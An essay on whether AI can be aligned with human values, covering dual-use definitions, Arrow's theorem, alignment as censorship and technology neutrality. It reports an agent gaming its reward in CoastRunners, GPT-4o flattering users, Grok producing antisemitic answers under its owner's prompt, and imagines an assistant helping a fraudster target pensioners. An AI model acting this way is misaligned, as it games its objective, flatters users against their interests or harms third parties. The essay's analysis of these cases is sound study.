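# Can AI and robots be aligned with human values, given the history of dual-use technologies?

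## What alignment, dual use and misuse mean

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. These systems range from chatbots to robots that carry loads or drive cars. The worry behind alignment dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure the machine has the purpose they really desire (quoted in Gabriel, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*).

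People often doubt that AI can be aligned with human values because, they argue, earlier technologies never were. The internet and social media spread both benefits and harms, and criminals wrote malware for the same computers that ran hospitals and banks. This doubt is hard to assess because "alignment" and "dual use" each have more than one meaning, and because people who share it often draw different conclusions from it.

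### Intent alignment and value alignment

In the narrower sense of alignment, an AI system is aligned with its operator, the person or organisation directing it, when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed this definition in 2018, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts from much the same one. A system with this property, called intent alignment, can still make mistakes. A care robot that mishears a request for coffee and brings tea is still aligned in this sense, because it was trying to bring what its owner wanted and better hearing would fix the mistake.

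Value alignment is broader than intent alignment. It requires a system to act in line with human values generally, including the values of people who never gave it an instruction. Suppose a fraudster asks an AI system for messages that will persuade pensioners to move their savings into his account. The system works out exactly what he wants, copies the tone of the victims' bank, asks which of them live alone, and points out that one draft would arouse suspicion. It is almost perfectly aligned with his intent but very poorly aligned with human values, because it gives the pensioners' interests no weight. Refusing his request would serve the pensioners better, but it would make the system less aligned with its operator's intent.

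Gabriel discusses six possible targets for alignment, ranging from bare obedience to morality, mostly by showing the problems with each. Following literal instructions is the crudest. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. An agent that understood the intention behind an instruction would avoid this, but intentions can be misinformed or cruel. An agent could instead infer what people want from their behaviour (their "revealed preferences"), but many different reward functions (numerical descriptions of what someone wants) fit the same behaviour equally well. This approach also has a moral problem, because people sometimes act out of addiction or spite.

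Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning does not remove the moral problem, because a well-informed person may still want to poison someone. Serving a person's objective interests would at least prevent self-harm, but it could also justify theft when stealing benefits the thief. Gabriel favours aligning the agent with values, so that it does what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. This approach is attractive partly because moral principles can combine obedience with limits. In Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, for example, a robot must obey people unless doing so would harm them.

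Every alignment target before values can mean serving a single person, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research has tended to concentrate on a single operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether an assistant should consider only its user or also the preferences and well-being of everyone else its actions affect.

Training practice tends to blur the distinction between usefulness and norms. Companies commonly aim for models that are "helpful, honest, and harmless". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) associates "helpful" with usefulness and "harmless" with norms, and places "honest" somewhere between them. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns people's judgements of a model's answers into a reward. It treats all those judgements alike, whether they express a deep moral commitment or a taste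 for shorter paragraphs. So we can't tell just from hearing that a model "is aligned" whether it would write the fraudster's letters.

### Dual use, narrow and broad

Export law defines dual use more narrowly. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The bureau's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications. *Dual use export controls*, a summary on the European Union's legal database, EUR-Lex, similarly defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes.

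The EU applies the definition through a list of items that exporters need permission to ship, including nuclear materials, electronics, computers, sensors and avionics. Controls also depend on intended use, so an unlisted dual-use item needs permission if it is meant for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The broad definition drops the military element. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, report that dual-use technologies in the widest sense are those "that could be used for either good or bad purposes". They object that this covers nearly everything. Kitchen knives, for example, account for at least half of knife crimes, but it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. Forge (2009) had already made the same objection in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*. He argued that if a merely possible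 bad use were enough, the category would become "unmanageably large" and regulators could never control what was in it.

Forge's remedy is to judge an item by the actual danger it poses at a particular time and place. He counts it as dual use if there is a high enough risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one, provided that weapons are not its main purpose. He holds that a threat requires a group that intends the harm, so an item's classification can change. Scissors, for example, are dual use from the airport security screen until the passenger leaves baggage reclaim. Ammonium nitrate is an ordinary fertiliser, but bomb-makers also use it, so Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply.

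Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest a different criterion, demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. In biology, "dual use research of concern" covers work whose results someone could directly divert to threaten public health, the environment or national security. They argue that powerful generative AI belongs in that class because it can make disinformation cheaper and more persuasive and can help with cyberattacks.

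Neither filter fits the historical argument neatly. Forge's covers only weapons, so it excludes fraud and harassment. The test of large-scale harm covers more, but someone still has to decide how large and how demonstrable the harm must be. Malware is hard to classify under any of these definitions. Forge holds that a thing with only bad uses raises no question of dual use. By that standard, the general-purpose computer is the dual-use technology, and most malware is one of its bad uses.

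People who cite the internet and social media as precedents are using "dual use" in the broad sense. In that sense, "AI is a dual-use technology" is true but nearly uninformative, because the same is true of scissors. The precedents are relevant only if they resemble AI in some more specific way, such as how easily the technology spreads or how much damage one user can do with it.

### Misuse, accident and structural harm

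Writers on AI risk long divided harms by cause into misuse and accidents, a division that *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes and extends. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose. The paper's examples include deepfakes (realistic but synthetic video, images or audio) used for political disruption, and drones used as mobile bombs. An accident is harm from a system behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something.

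Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both labels consider only the last step before the harm. Harm can also be structural, arising from the incentives and competition around a technology without any misuse or malfunction. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped to start and widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The trains ran as their builders intended, and no one needed to misuse them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

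One can distinguish misuse, accidents and structural harms by asking what would have prevented them. For misuse, the test is what would have happened if the malicious person had been without access or had other motives. For an accident, it is whether a more careful or competent engineer would have prevented the harm. If the harm is structural, changing any one person's behaviour leaves the risk roughly the same, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures.

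Real cases can belong under more than one heading. When an Uber test car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that technical improvements "are not sufficient by themselves" and that the pressures have to change as well. One crash cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that investigators can miss the cause if they look only at the faulty component.

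Intent alignment addresses one important source of accidents, a system whose goals differ from its operator's, but it does not prevent harm by an operator who intends it. Value alignment would also reduce misuse, because the system would consider the victim's interests. Neither kind of alignment would have done much to prevent the harm from the railway timetables.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

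Someone who says "AI can't be aligned" may mean that alignment is impossible, that it can never be complete, or that it would not be enough. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

The boldest claim is that alignment *cannot be achieved*. It means that no amount of work will produce AI systems that reliably try to do what their operators want or respect human values. Part of the case for it is technical. Agents find unintended ways to earn their reward, and people may be unable to judge the work of systems far more capable than themselves. The other part is that people disagree about values, so there may seem to be nothing definite to align a system with.

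Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim for alignment, which is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim, which is to align it with the best scheme for a whole society or the world. Moral disagreement is a serious obstacle to the maximalist aim but a much smaller one to the minimalist aim, because people who disagree about religion or taxation can still agree that a household robot should not burn the house down. Gabriel thinks even the maximalist aim requires principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than the discovery of the true moral theory.

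The claim that alignment can never be complete is weaker and better supported. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues for it by analogy with economic contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to draft, because the parties expect to learn more later, and sometimes because one side benefits from the gaps. Designers who specify a reward for an AI system are in a similar position, and the paper advises them to plan for a lasting difference between what the system pursues and what people want.

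*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) restates the point for language models. A complete contract would need to specify the right reward *r(x, y)* for every possible pair of input *x* and model output *y*. Nobody can list all the pairs, and even for those that are listed, translating human values into a number remains hard.

An incomplete specification can be good enough. Employment contracts leave most things unsaid, and most people still do their jobs tolerably well. But Gabriel draws a reason for caution from research on proxy objectives, the measurable targets that a system optimises in place of what people want. Even when a proxy is almost right, the outcome that scores highest on it can be disastrous by the true standard. Whether an incomplete specification is tolerable therefore seems to depend on how strongly the system optimises its target and whether people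 can correct it in time.

The remaining claim is that alignment *would not be enough*, even if the technical work succeeded. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend a version of this claim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical systems superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. An AGI that faithfully pursues human goals will pursue bad ones if the relevant humans have them, and its operators could use it to take control of everyone else. Such a plan depends on alignment, because operators cannot carry it out with a system they are unable to direct. It is therefore somewhat inconsistent to argue both that alignment is impossible and that malicious people will use obedient machines against others.

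Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that other techniques could in principle avoid this. They rely on good governance for much of the remaining protection. Their argument concerns alignment in the narrow sense and systems that do not yet exist, and they say only that a milder tradeoff might hold for present systems. A system with value alignment would refuse the fraudster, so for such a system their claim has to rest on structural harm or on the difficulty of making that refusal robust.

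These distinctions lead to four positions on what the history of technology implies for AI alignment. The first is that people never aligned earlier technologies with human values, so they should not expect to align AI. The second is that tools are neutral and misuse comes from people, so no technical work on AI can remove it. The third is that AI is a normal technology whose harms societies can contain by adapting, as they have with earlier inventions, even if alignment stays imperfect. The fourth is that the precedents are misleading, because an AI system can pursue goals and act on its own, so aligning it poses a problem that earlier tools never did.

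## The argument that past technologies were never aligned

People who expect AI to turn out like earlier technologies often say that nobody managed to align the internet, so nobody will align AI. The full argument has more parts.

1. People have never aligned a major technology, such as the internet or social media, with human values.
2. They failed because of causes that keep returning. Makers profit from something other than their users' good, people disagree about values, and open access lets in users who mean harm.
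3. The same causes are present in AI.
4. Nothing about AI, or about current work on aligning it, is strong enough to overcome them.
5. So people should expect to fail with AI too.

The conclusion is that we should not expect AI to be aligned with human values, which is a weaker claim than saying alignment is impossible. Someone who accepts it can still believe that AI systems will do what their operators want, and may worry for that reason.

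Premises 2 to 4 turn the argument from a list of failures into a claim about their causes. The claim is fairly resilient, because removing one cause leaves the others in place. A charity with no interest in profit would still have to decide whose values its model should follow. Even if everyone agreed on those values, a fraudster could download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and retrain it to ignore them. The fourth premise is the most open to doubt, because it is a claim about AI that the history of other technologies cannot establish.

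### Profit and the people meant to restrain it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that is told to maximise paperclip production and takes over the world's resources to do it. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argues that people have already built machines like this. Borrowing an idea from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, he describes corporations as "slow AIs" with an overriding instruction to increase profits and shareholder value. His examples include fossil fuel companies that deny climate change and once-idealistic internet companies that ended up making addictive products.

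The analogy is most useful for understanding oversight. Executives and boards could restrain corporations, but companies pay them partly in stock options, so they profit from the pursuit of a higher share price that they should be keeping in check. O'Reilly's worst example is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings to doctors. Purdue eventually faced penalties, but most of the damage had already happened. Since corporations also own and manage AI systems, O'Reilly expects the systems to inherit corporate objectives.

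Something like this happened in April 2025, when GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, began to praise almost anything its users told it, including absurd business plans and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI then made the model less flattering. The fault came from what the company had rewarded, including users' thumbs-up ratings, since people tend to approve of answers that flatter them. The episode supports premise 3, because the commercial incentive clearly contributed to the problem. It also counts a little against premise 4, since the company had reasons to correct the problem once users complained. A subtler fault that kept customers happy might have lasted much longer.

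The historian Yuval Noah Harari finds the same problem well beyond companies. According to *The Alignment Problem* (2026), a reader's essay on his book *Nexus*, Harari thinks Napoleon and George W. Bush both pursued short-term military goals that did not fit their countries' long-term ones. He sees the same mistake in platforms that maximise user engagement.

O'Reilly thinks there is little hope of alignment unless corporations change their objectives, and he proposes compulsory registration and audits for powerful models. He also wants developers to train models to do well enough on several goals at once, with profit as a constraint, much as a driver watches the fuel gauge. However, he picked failures and did not compare them with companies that made money by serving people well, so his examples show that profit can defeat oversight but not how often it does.

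### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose someone lists ten technologies and judges that people aligned none of them. The rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of trials so far and *s* is the number of successes. The eleventh technology would therefore have a 1/12 chance of being aligned, or about 8%.

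The formula assumes that every technology has the same unknown chance *p* of ending up aligned and that, before any evidence, all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. The probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so after seeing them we should give most weight to values of *p* near zero. The new average of *p* is the integral of *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ divided by the integral of (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 1/132 divided by 1/11, or 1/12.

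So even on the doubter's own count, the rule does not justify saying "never". The figure of 1/12 is not very firm either, because with only ten cases the result depends a good deal on what one assumed beforehand. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, turns the same ten failures into a chance of 1/22. An assumption that allows that success may be impossible can make the chance far smaller still, though never quite zero.

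It depends even more on which cases go on the list. The figures below all come from Laplace's formula, and the lists are illustrations.

| Comparison cases | Successes | Chance for the next technology |
|---|---|---|
| The internet, social media and malware | 0 of 3 | 1/5 (20%) |
| Ten technologies, none of them aligned | 0 of 10 | 1/12 (about 8%) |
| The same ten and four that count as successes | 4 of 14 | 5/16 (about 31%) |
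| A hundred technologies, under a standard that none can meet | 0 of 100 | 1/102 (about 1%) |

Someone who wanted a particular number of successes could get four by including passenger aviation or some of the dangerous technologies whose misuse governments managed to limit, or none by excluding these as too unlike AI. The formula can't be used to decide which choice is right. Even the shortest list is questionable, because malware is arguably just a bad use of computers.

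The cases are also not independent. Social media runs on the internet and most malware spreads through it, so the three failures may provide less evidence than three separate trials would. And if the designers of a technology never tried to build human values into it, its later harms are little evidence of what happens when people do try.

Laplace saw the general problem himself. He used his rule to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises, and got about 1.8 million to one. He added that the number would be far greater for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. A person who knows why something happens should rely on that knowledge rather than on a count of past cases. The same applies to AI, although knowledge of the causes could move that estimate in either direction.

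The count of zero aligned technologies depends on what "aligned" means. If a technology is fully aligned only when nobody ever uses it for harm, then no technology has met that standard and none will. Writing and the postal service both fail because people have used them for blackmail. A doubter could extend the list of past technologies to a hundred and lower the estimated chance of aligning AI to 1%, but that figure would reflect the definition and would be just as low for any other new technology, such as a new kind of bicycle.

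*Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake* objects to the standard itself, arguing that alignment is something people maintain, just as parents never "solve" child-rearing and a marriage needs attention for as long as it lasts. This seems right, although the comparison assumes that mistakes stay small enough to correct afterwards, and people disagree about whether that holds for AI. A more informative standard would be whether a technology's harms stayed tolerable given its benefits. Many technologies would meet it and some would not, so the argument would have to proceed case by case.

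### Disagreement about values and Arrow's theorem

Better incentives might weaken the profit motive, but they would not make people agree. *Can AI Achieve What We Never Could*, an essay from outside the alignment field, treats disagreement as the fundamental obstacle. It rejects the assumption that anyone can formalise human values, unify them and judge them against a stable standard of what is right.

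A mathematical result seems to support this pessimism. Suppose three people have to decide what a chatbot should do when an adult asks how to carry out an extreme fast. It could refuse (A), give general information with a warning (B), or answer in full (C). The first person is cautious and ranks the options A, B, C. The second prefers the compromise and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants a full answer but thinks a partial one is the most dangerous option, and ranks them C, A, B.

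If they vote on the options in pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The group's preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is coherent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in the early 1950s that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked whether any of them could meet some modest-looking requirements. In plain words, the requirements are these:

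- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

According to Arrow's theorem, no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet all of the theorem's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the formal version.

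The requirement to ignore third options is the least intuitive, and one thing it rules out is a points system. Suppose three people rank four answers, with four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. One person ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first person then moves B to the bottom of their list, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. Such a rule gives people a reason to lie about their preferences, which could matter if an organised group were rating a model's answers.

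Reinforcement learning from human feedback faces the same problem because it has to combine many raters' judgements into a single reward. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) concludes that no unique voting rule can train models this way while treating every rater equally. It also applies a result from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting each person decide private matters for themselves. The paper infers that a democratic method of training on human feedback cannot let more than one rater build in private ethical preferences regardless of what the others prefer.

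These results show that no formula can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent and fair answer, but decisions can still be fair if people give up one of Arrow's requirements or supply more information than a ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) takes this view. It recommends that alignment draw on the large literature that followed Arrow's theorem, which studies what becomes possible when the requirements are weaker.

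People's preferences are often more orderly than the theorem allows for, which offers one way around it. Suppose the third person above disliked refusals more than half-answers and ranked the options C, B, A. All three rankings would then fit a single scale from strict to permissive, with each person liking options less the further they lie from a favourite point. The compromise B would beat both alternatives. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and preferences of this shape, majority voting never produces a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports some evidence that discussion can move people's preferences towards this pattern.

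Another way out is to ask for grades. Return to the original three people, whose votes went in a circle, and let them grade each option from "excellent" through "good", "acceptable" and "poor" to "terrible":

| | A: refuse | B: inform and warn | C: answer in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | excellent | good | terrible |
| Second person | terrible | excellent | acceptable |
| Third person | poor | terrible | excellent |
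| Middle grade | poor | good | acceptable |

Nobody's ranking has changed, but the middle grades put B first, C second and A last. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem does not cover this kind of voting. But grading works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "poor". If their thresholds for each grade may differ widely, a similar impossibility result applies. People from different cultures who rate a chatbot's answers might well differ in this way.

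Other proposals help less. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that a common one is to consider only the Pareto front, the set of options that nobody can improve on without making things worse for someone else. In the fasting example this set contains A, B and C, so the group is no closer to a decision. Some alignment researchers instead rely on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which an AI system's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual ones, but someone has to choose the weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether preferences should be added up at all, on practical, political and foundational grounds.

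Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments and committees as much as to AI, so it isn't an objection to AI alignment in particular. Anyone who uses it to show that AI alignment is impossible should probably also accept the political scientist William Riker's 1982 conclusion that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Most people don't accept that conclusion, because elected governments often reach decisions that their citizens can live with. The theorem also doesn't rule out respecting preferences that everyone shares. If everyone ranks "help a stranger make nerve gas" last, any rule that respects unanimous preferences will rank it last too.

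AI may still be a harder case than a parliament in one respect, because a single company can apply its answer to users in many countries at once, while a parliament legislates for one country.

### Fair procedures in place of agreement

Gabriel accepts that people will go on disagreeing about values but argues that this does not make alignment impossible. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he holds that reasonable people can have different beliefs about value. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on people who disagree. He therefore looks for fair principles instead, and calls the problem political rather than metaphysical.

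Existing agreement is the most concrete place to look. People can support the same principle for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights, because they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the widely supported rights against violence give an AI system little guidance about what to do, and there is less support for rights to goods such as health care, which would guide it better. Human rights doctrine also deals mainly with how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out how it applies to a chatbot.

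Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Corporations and private industry had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation. He concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

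A better approach might be a hypothetical choice like the one Rawls described, in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks people in that position would probably want AI that reduces the risk of accidents and misuse. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. But nobody can actually make this choice behind the veil, so the answer depends on who imagines it.

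People actually endorse the result of a real vote, which gives it a legitimacy that a thought experiment lacks. But voting brings back Arrow's problem and raises the questions of who gets to vote and who decides that. Gabriel follows Sen in treating the design of voting rules as an art in which no system is perfect. He also warns that under any method of collecting opinions, it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices as normal.

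Gabriel's reply answers the claim that disagreement makes alignment impossible in principle. It is less reassuring about practice, because a fair procedure constrains an AI system only if whoever controls the system chooses to follow it. The overseers O'Reilly describes had good financial reasons not to.

### Alignment methods in a censor's hands

The historical argument treats AI as a dual-use technology and alignment as the attempted solution. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that alignment is dual-use as well. The techniques that stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a massacre, and they don't determine which use a developer will choose. Ball and Hackemann therefore accuse alignment researchers, themselves included, of unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit".

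Developers can intervene at several stages. Selecting the training data has the deepest effect, because a model cannot repeat a fact it never encountered unless someone supplies it later. However, filtering the data requires the resources to train a model from scratch. Training on preferences or written guidelines takes fewer resources, and a censor can steer it by picking sympathetic raters or rewriting the guidelines, but determined users can sometimes get around this training. The tools that need the fewest resources, including answer filters and the system prompt, operate while the model is running. The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the provider can rewrite in minutes.

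Ball and Hackemann find examples at every stage, with the fullest evidence from China. Rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to conform to "socialist core values". Chinese developers screen their training data for politically sensitive keywords. The regulator reportedly also has them prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Some Western systems also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in it has already passed through state censorship.

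Private owners can do the same. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and its tone soon shifted. Grok also began to promote claims of a white genocide in South Africa. The changes apparently came through the system prompt. After an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok gave antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. It had followed its owner's instructions at the expense of its users, and the owner presumably did not want all of the consequences either.

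It is unsurprising that alignment methods have bad uses, in the broad sense of dual use. Ball and Hackemann go further by showing who can misuse each method and at what cost. They want alignment research to continue because unaligned systems also hurt people and the stakes rise as systems become more autonomous. They recommend disclosure to independent auditors, tests for suppressed information, public education, and competition between many models so that users can switch.

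They also consider critics on both sides. A libertarian might point out that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every Word document for dangerous content. The same critic might welcome jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, as protection against censorship. A sceptic might reply that governments can already ban models outright, and that courts in liberal democracies restrain both governments and companies. The point about bans is true but not very comforting, because people generally know when their government has banned a chatbot but may not notice when a helpful one leaves things out.

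This evidence counts somewhat against the claim that alignment cannot work, since each success in censorship is also a partial success in intent alignment. It is much stronger evidence that alignment would not be enough. It also raises a difficulty for Gabriel's appeal to human rights. Ball and Hackemann count censorship as misuse when it violates internationally recognised rights, which virtually every state has formally committed to uphold. China has made that commitment, but its regulator still required developers to prepare political prompts that their models must refuse.

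## The claim that misuse is a human problem

Both censors and safety teams can use alignment methods, and many people think technology in general is similarly neutral. On this view, a tool does whatever its user wants, so anyone who uses it to hurt others is to blame. The best-known version is the American National Rifle Association's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". The mathematician Hannah Fry, quoted in Heyndels's *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), makes a similar point about GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas.

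If the same is true of AI, the remedies for misuse must act on people, for example through laws, education and better institutions.

### The case for neutral tools

The philosophical view behind this argument is technology neutrality, the thesis that tools carry no values of their own. Few philosophers defend it in print, but Joseph Pitt does in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) reconstructs Pitt's argument from two premises. The first is that if an artifact contains values in any interesting sense, we should be able to identify them by examining it. The second is that we can't. The conclusion is that artifacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

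Pitt asks his readers to point to the value in the plans for a road bridge. They could point to the arrow that gives the bridge's height, but that is only a number, like the depth of the roadbed. Looking at the finished bridge doesn't help either, because it consists of stones and paving, and values have no colour or weight. People also disagree about what an object stands for. The football stadium at Virginia Tech might mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain.

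Pitt accepts that engineers make value judgements. For example, someone who adopts a cheaper way to cast concrete ceilings must decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and the answer depends on how much they care about safety compared with cost. But he thinks it is trivial to say that decisions about technology involve values, because all human decisions do. He also suspects that people blame machines to avoid responsibility for their own choices.

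David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, rejects neutrality but first gives a strong argument for it. An invention affects the world only when someone uses it, or when others react to the possibility that someone will. If the overall effect is bad, the user either knew it would be and went ahead because of bad preferences, or acted out of ignorance. Either way, a fact about the user explains the bad effect. This holds even for the Nazi gas chambers, since nobody would have built them without a wish to murder people. A defender of neutrality therefore doesn't have to claim that every technology has a good use, and Wayne Iba (2014) makes this point in his title, *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*.

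However, the practical conclusion doesn't follow from this. Pitt's argument is about where values are located, not what would reduce misuse. Even if a gun contains no values, it can still matter how easily a child can fire it. *On Guns and other Devices*, an essay on Simon Fraser University's website, notes that the NRA uses the slogan to oppose gun control. But neutrality doesn't support that position, because if the danger comes from certain people, that is a reason to check who is buying guns.

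### Winner and the Long Island bridges

In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner described two ways in which artifacts can be political. A design can settle a dispute within a community in favour of some of its members, and some technologies seem to require, or at least best fit, a particular political arrangement. Nuclear weapons are an example of the second, because a state that owns them needs a strict chain of command to control them.

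Winner's famous example of a design that settles a dispute concerns Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks. Winner argued that Moses had his engineers build the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses, so that Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. The evidence came from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, in which the planner Lee Koppelman recalled that Moses had made sure buses could never use his parkways. Winner relied on Koppelman again in the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*.

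In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Bernward Joerges (1999) disputed this evidence and concluded that the story is "counterfactual". The sociologist Bruno Latour (2022) says instead that the bridges were low because the plans explicitly aimed to keep trucks off the parkways, and that Moses gave other expressways bridges of normal height. Latour also doubts that anyone can read a designer's intentions from a design. In nineteenth-century Paris, architects provided back stairs to keep servants apart from their employers and never expected students to end up using them.

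The dispute about Moses matters less than its fame suggests. Heyndels points out that Pitt claims artifacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample would refute the claim even if Moses was innocent. There are also less contested examples, such as city benches with bars or spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping on them.

Miller proposes a test for such cases. An artifact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well and those features have no other reasonable justification. Spikes on a bench pass easily. A bar between two seats is less clear, because it might also help an elderly person stand up. If Latour is right about the trucks, the bridges probably fail the test, since keeping trucks off a parkway would be another reasonable justification.

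Heyndels thinks Miller's reply to Pitt is too weak, because Pitt can always say that the steel and concrete are indifferent to human purposes. Heyndels's own reply is that a bridge is also something people made to perform a function, which historians and sociologists can discover through ordinary research. Some functions are unintended. In 2009, for example, a widely watched video showed an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. On this account, the argument about Moses is a factual dispute that better evidence could settle.

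Miller answers the charge of triviality well by pointing out that objects outlast the decisions behind them. New York's subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms. Its designers could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it. The people who run the subway today may care a great deal about wheelchair users, but wheelchair users still can't use the stairs. This matters for misuse, whether or not we describe the stairs as containing a value, because an object can limit what people do regardless of what they want.

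### How tools change what people choose

Pitt holds that machines don't make anyone do anything. Miller replies that they often do. A wall around a luxury housing complex makes the neighbours walk round it, and an uncomfortable toilet seat at work sends employees back to their desks sooner.

A gun's effect on the person who carries it is harder to determine. Miller discusses the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's view that a gun turns its holder into a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. The writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would eventually pull the trigger. Santa Clara University's *Time to Re-think a Bad Slogan* takes the middle position that guns don't compel people to kill but can habituate them to it. Personal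 testimony can't show which of these experiences is typical.

Morrow avoids this problem by looking at how inventions reduce the money, time, effort or emotional strain needed to achieve a goal. He imagines a theatre lover called Iris who lives three hours from New York. She would enjoy a Broadway show more than a local one, but not enough to justify six hours of travel. When a new high-speed train cuts the round trip to two hours, she starts going to Broadway, although her tastes haven't changed.

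In the same way, decent people can start to cause harm. Industrial fishing equipment makes it easy to catch more fish than a fishery can replace. Once enough boats do this, a captain who holds back loses income without saving the fish. All the captains end up worse off, although none of them wanted that. Television can have a similar effect on one person, because watching it is pleasant right away, while learning a language is rewarding only years later.

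Defenders of neutrality might reply that selfishness and impatience are vices, so the fault still lies with the users. Morrow thinks these failings are too ordinary to condemn. He argues that nearly everyone has them, even if they are vices, and that blaming them is like saying the problem with a toxic insecticide is people's susceptibility to poison.

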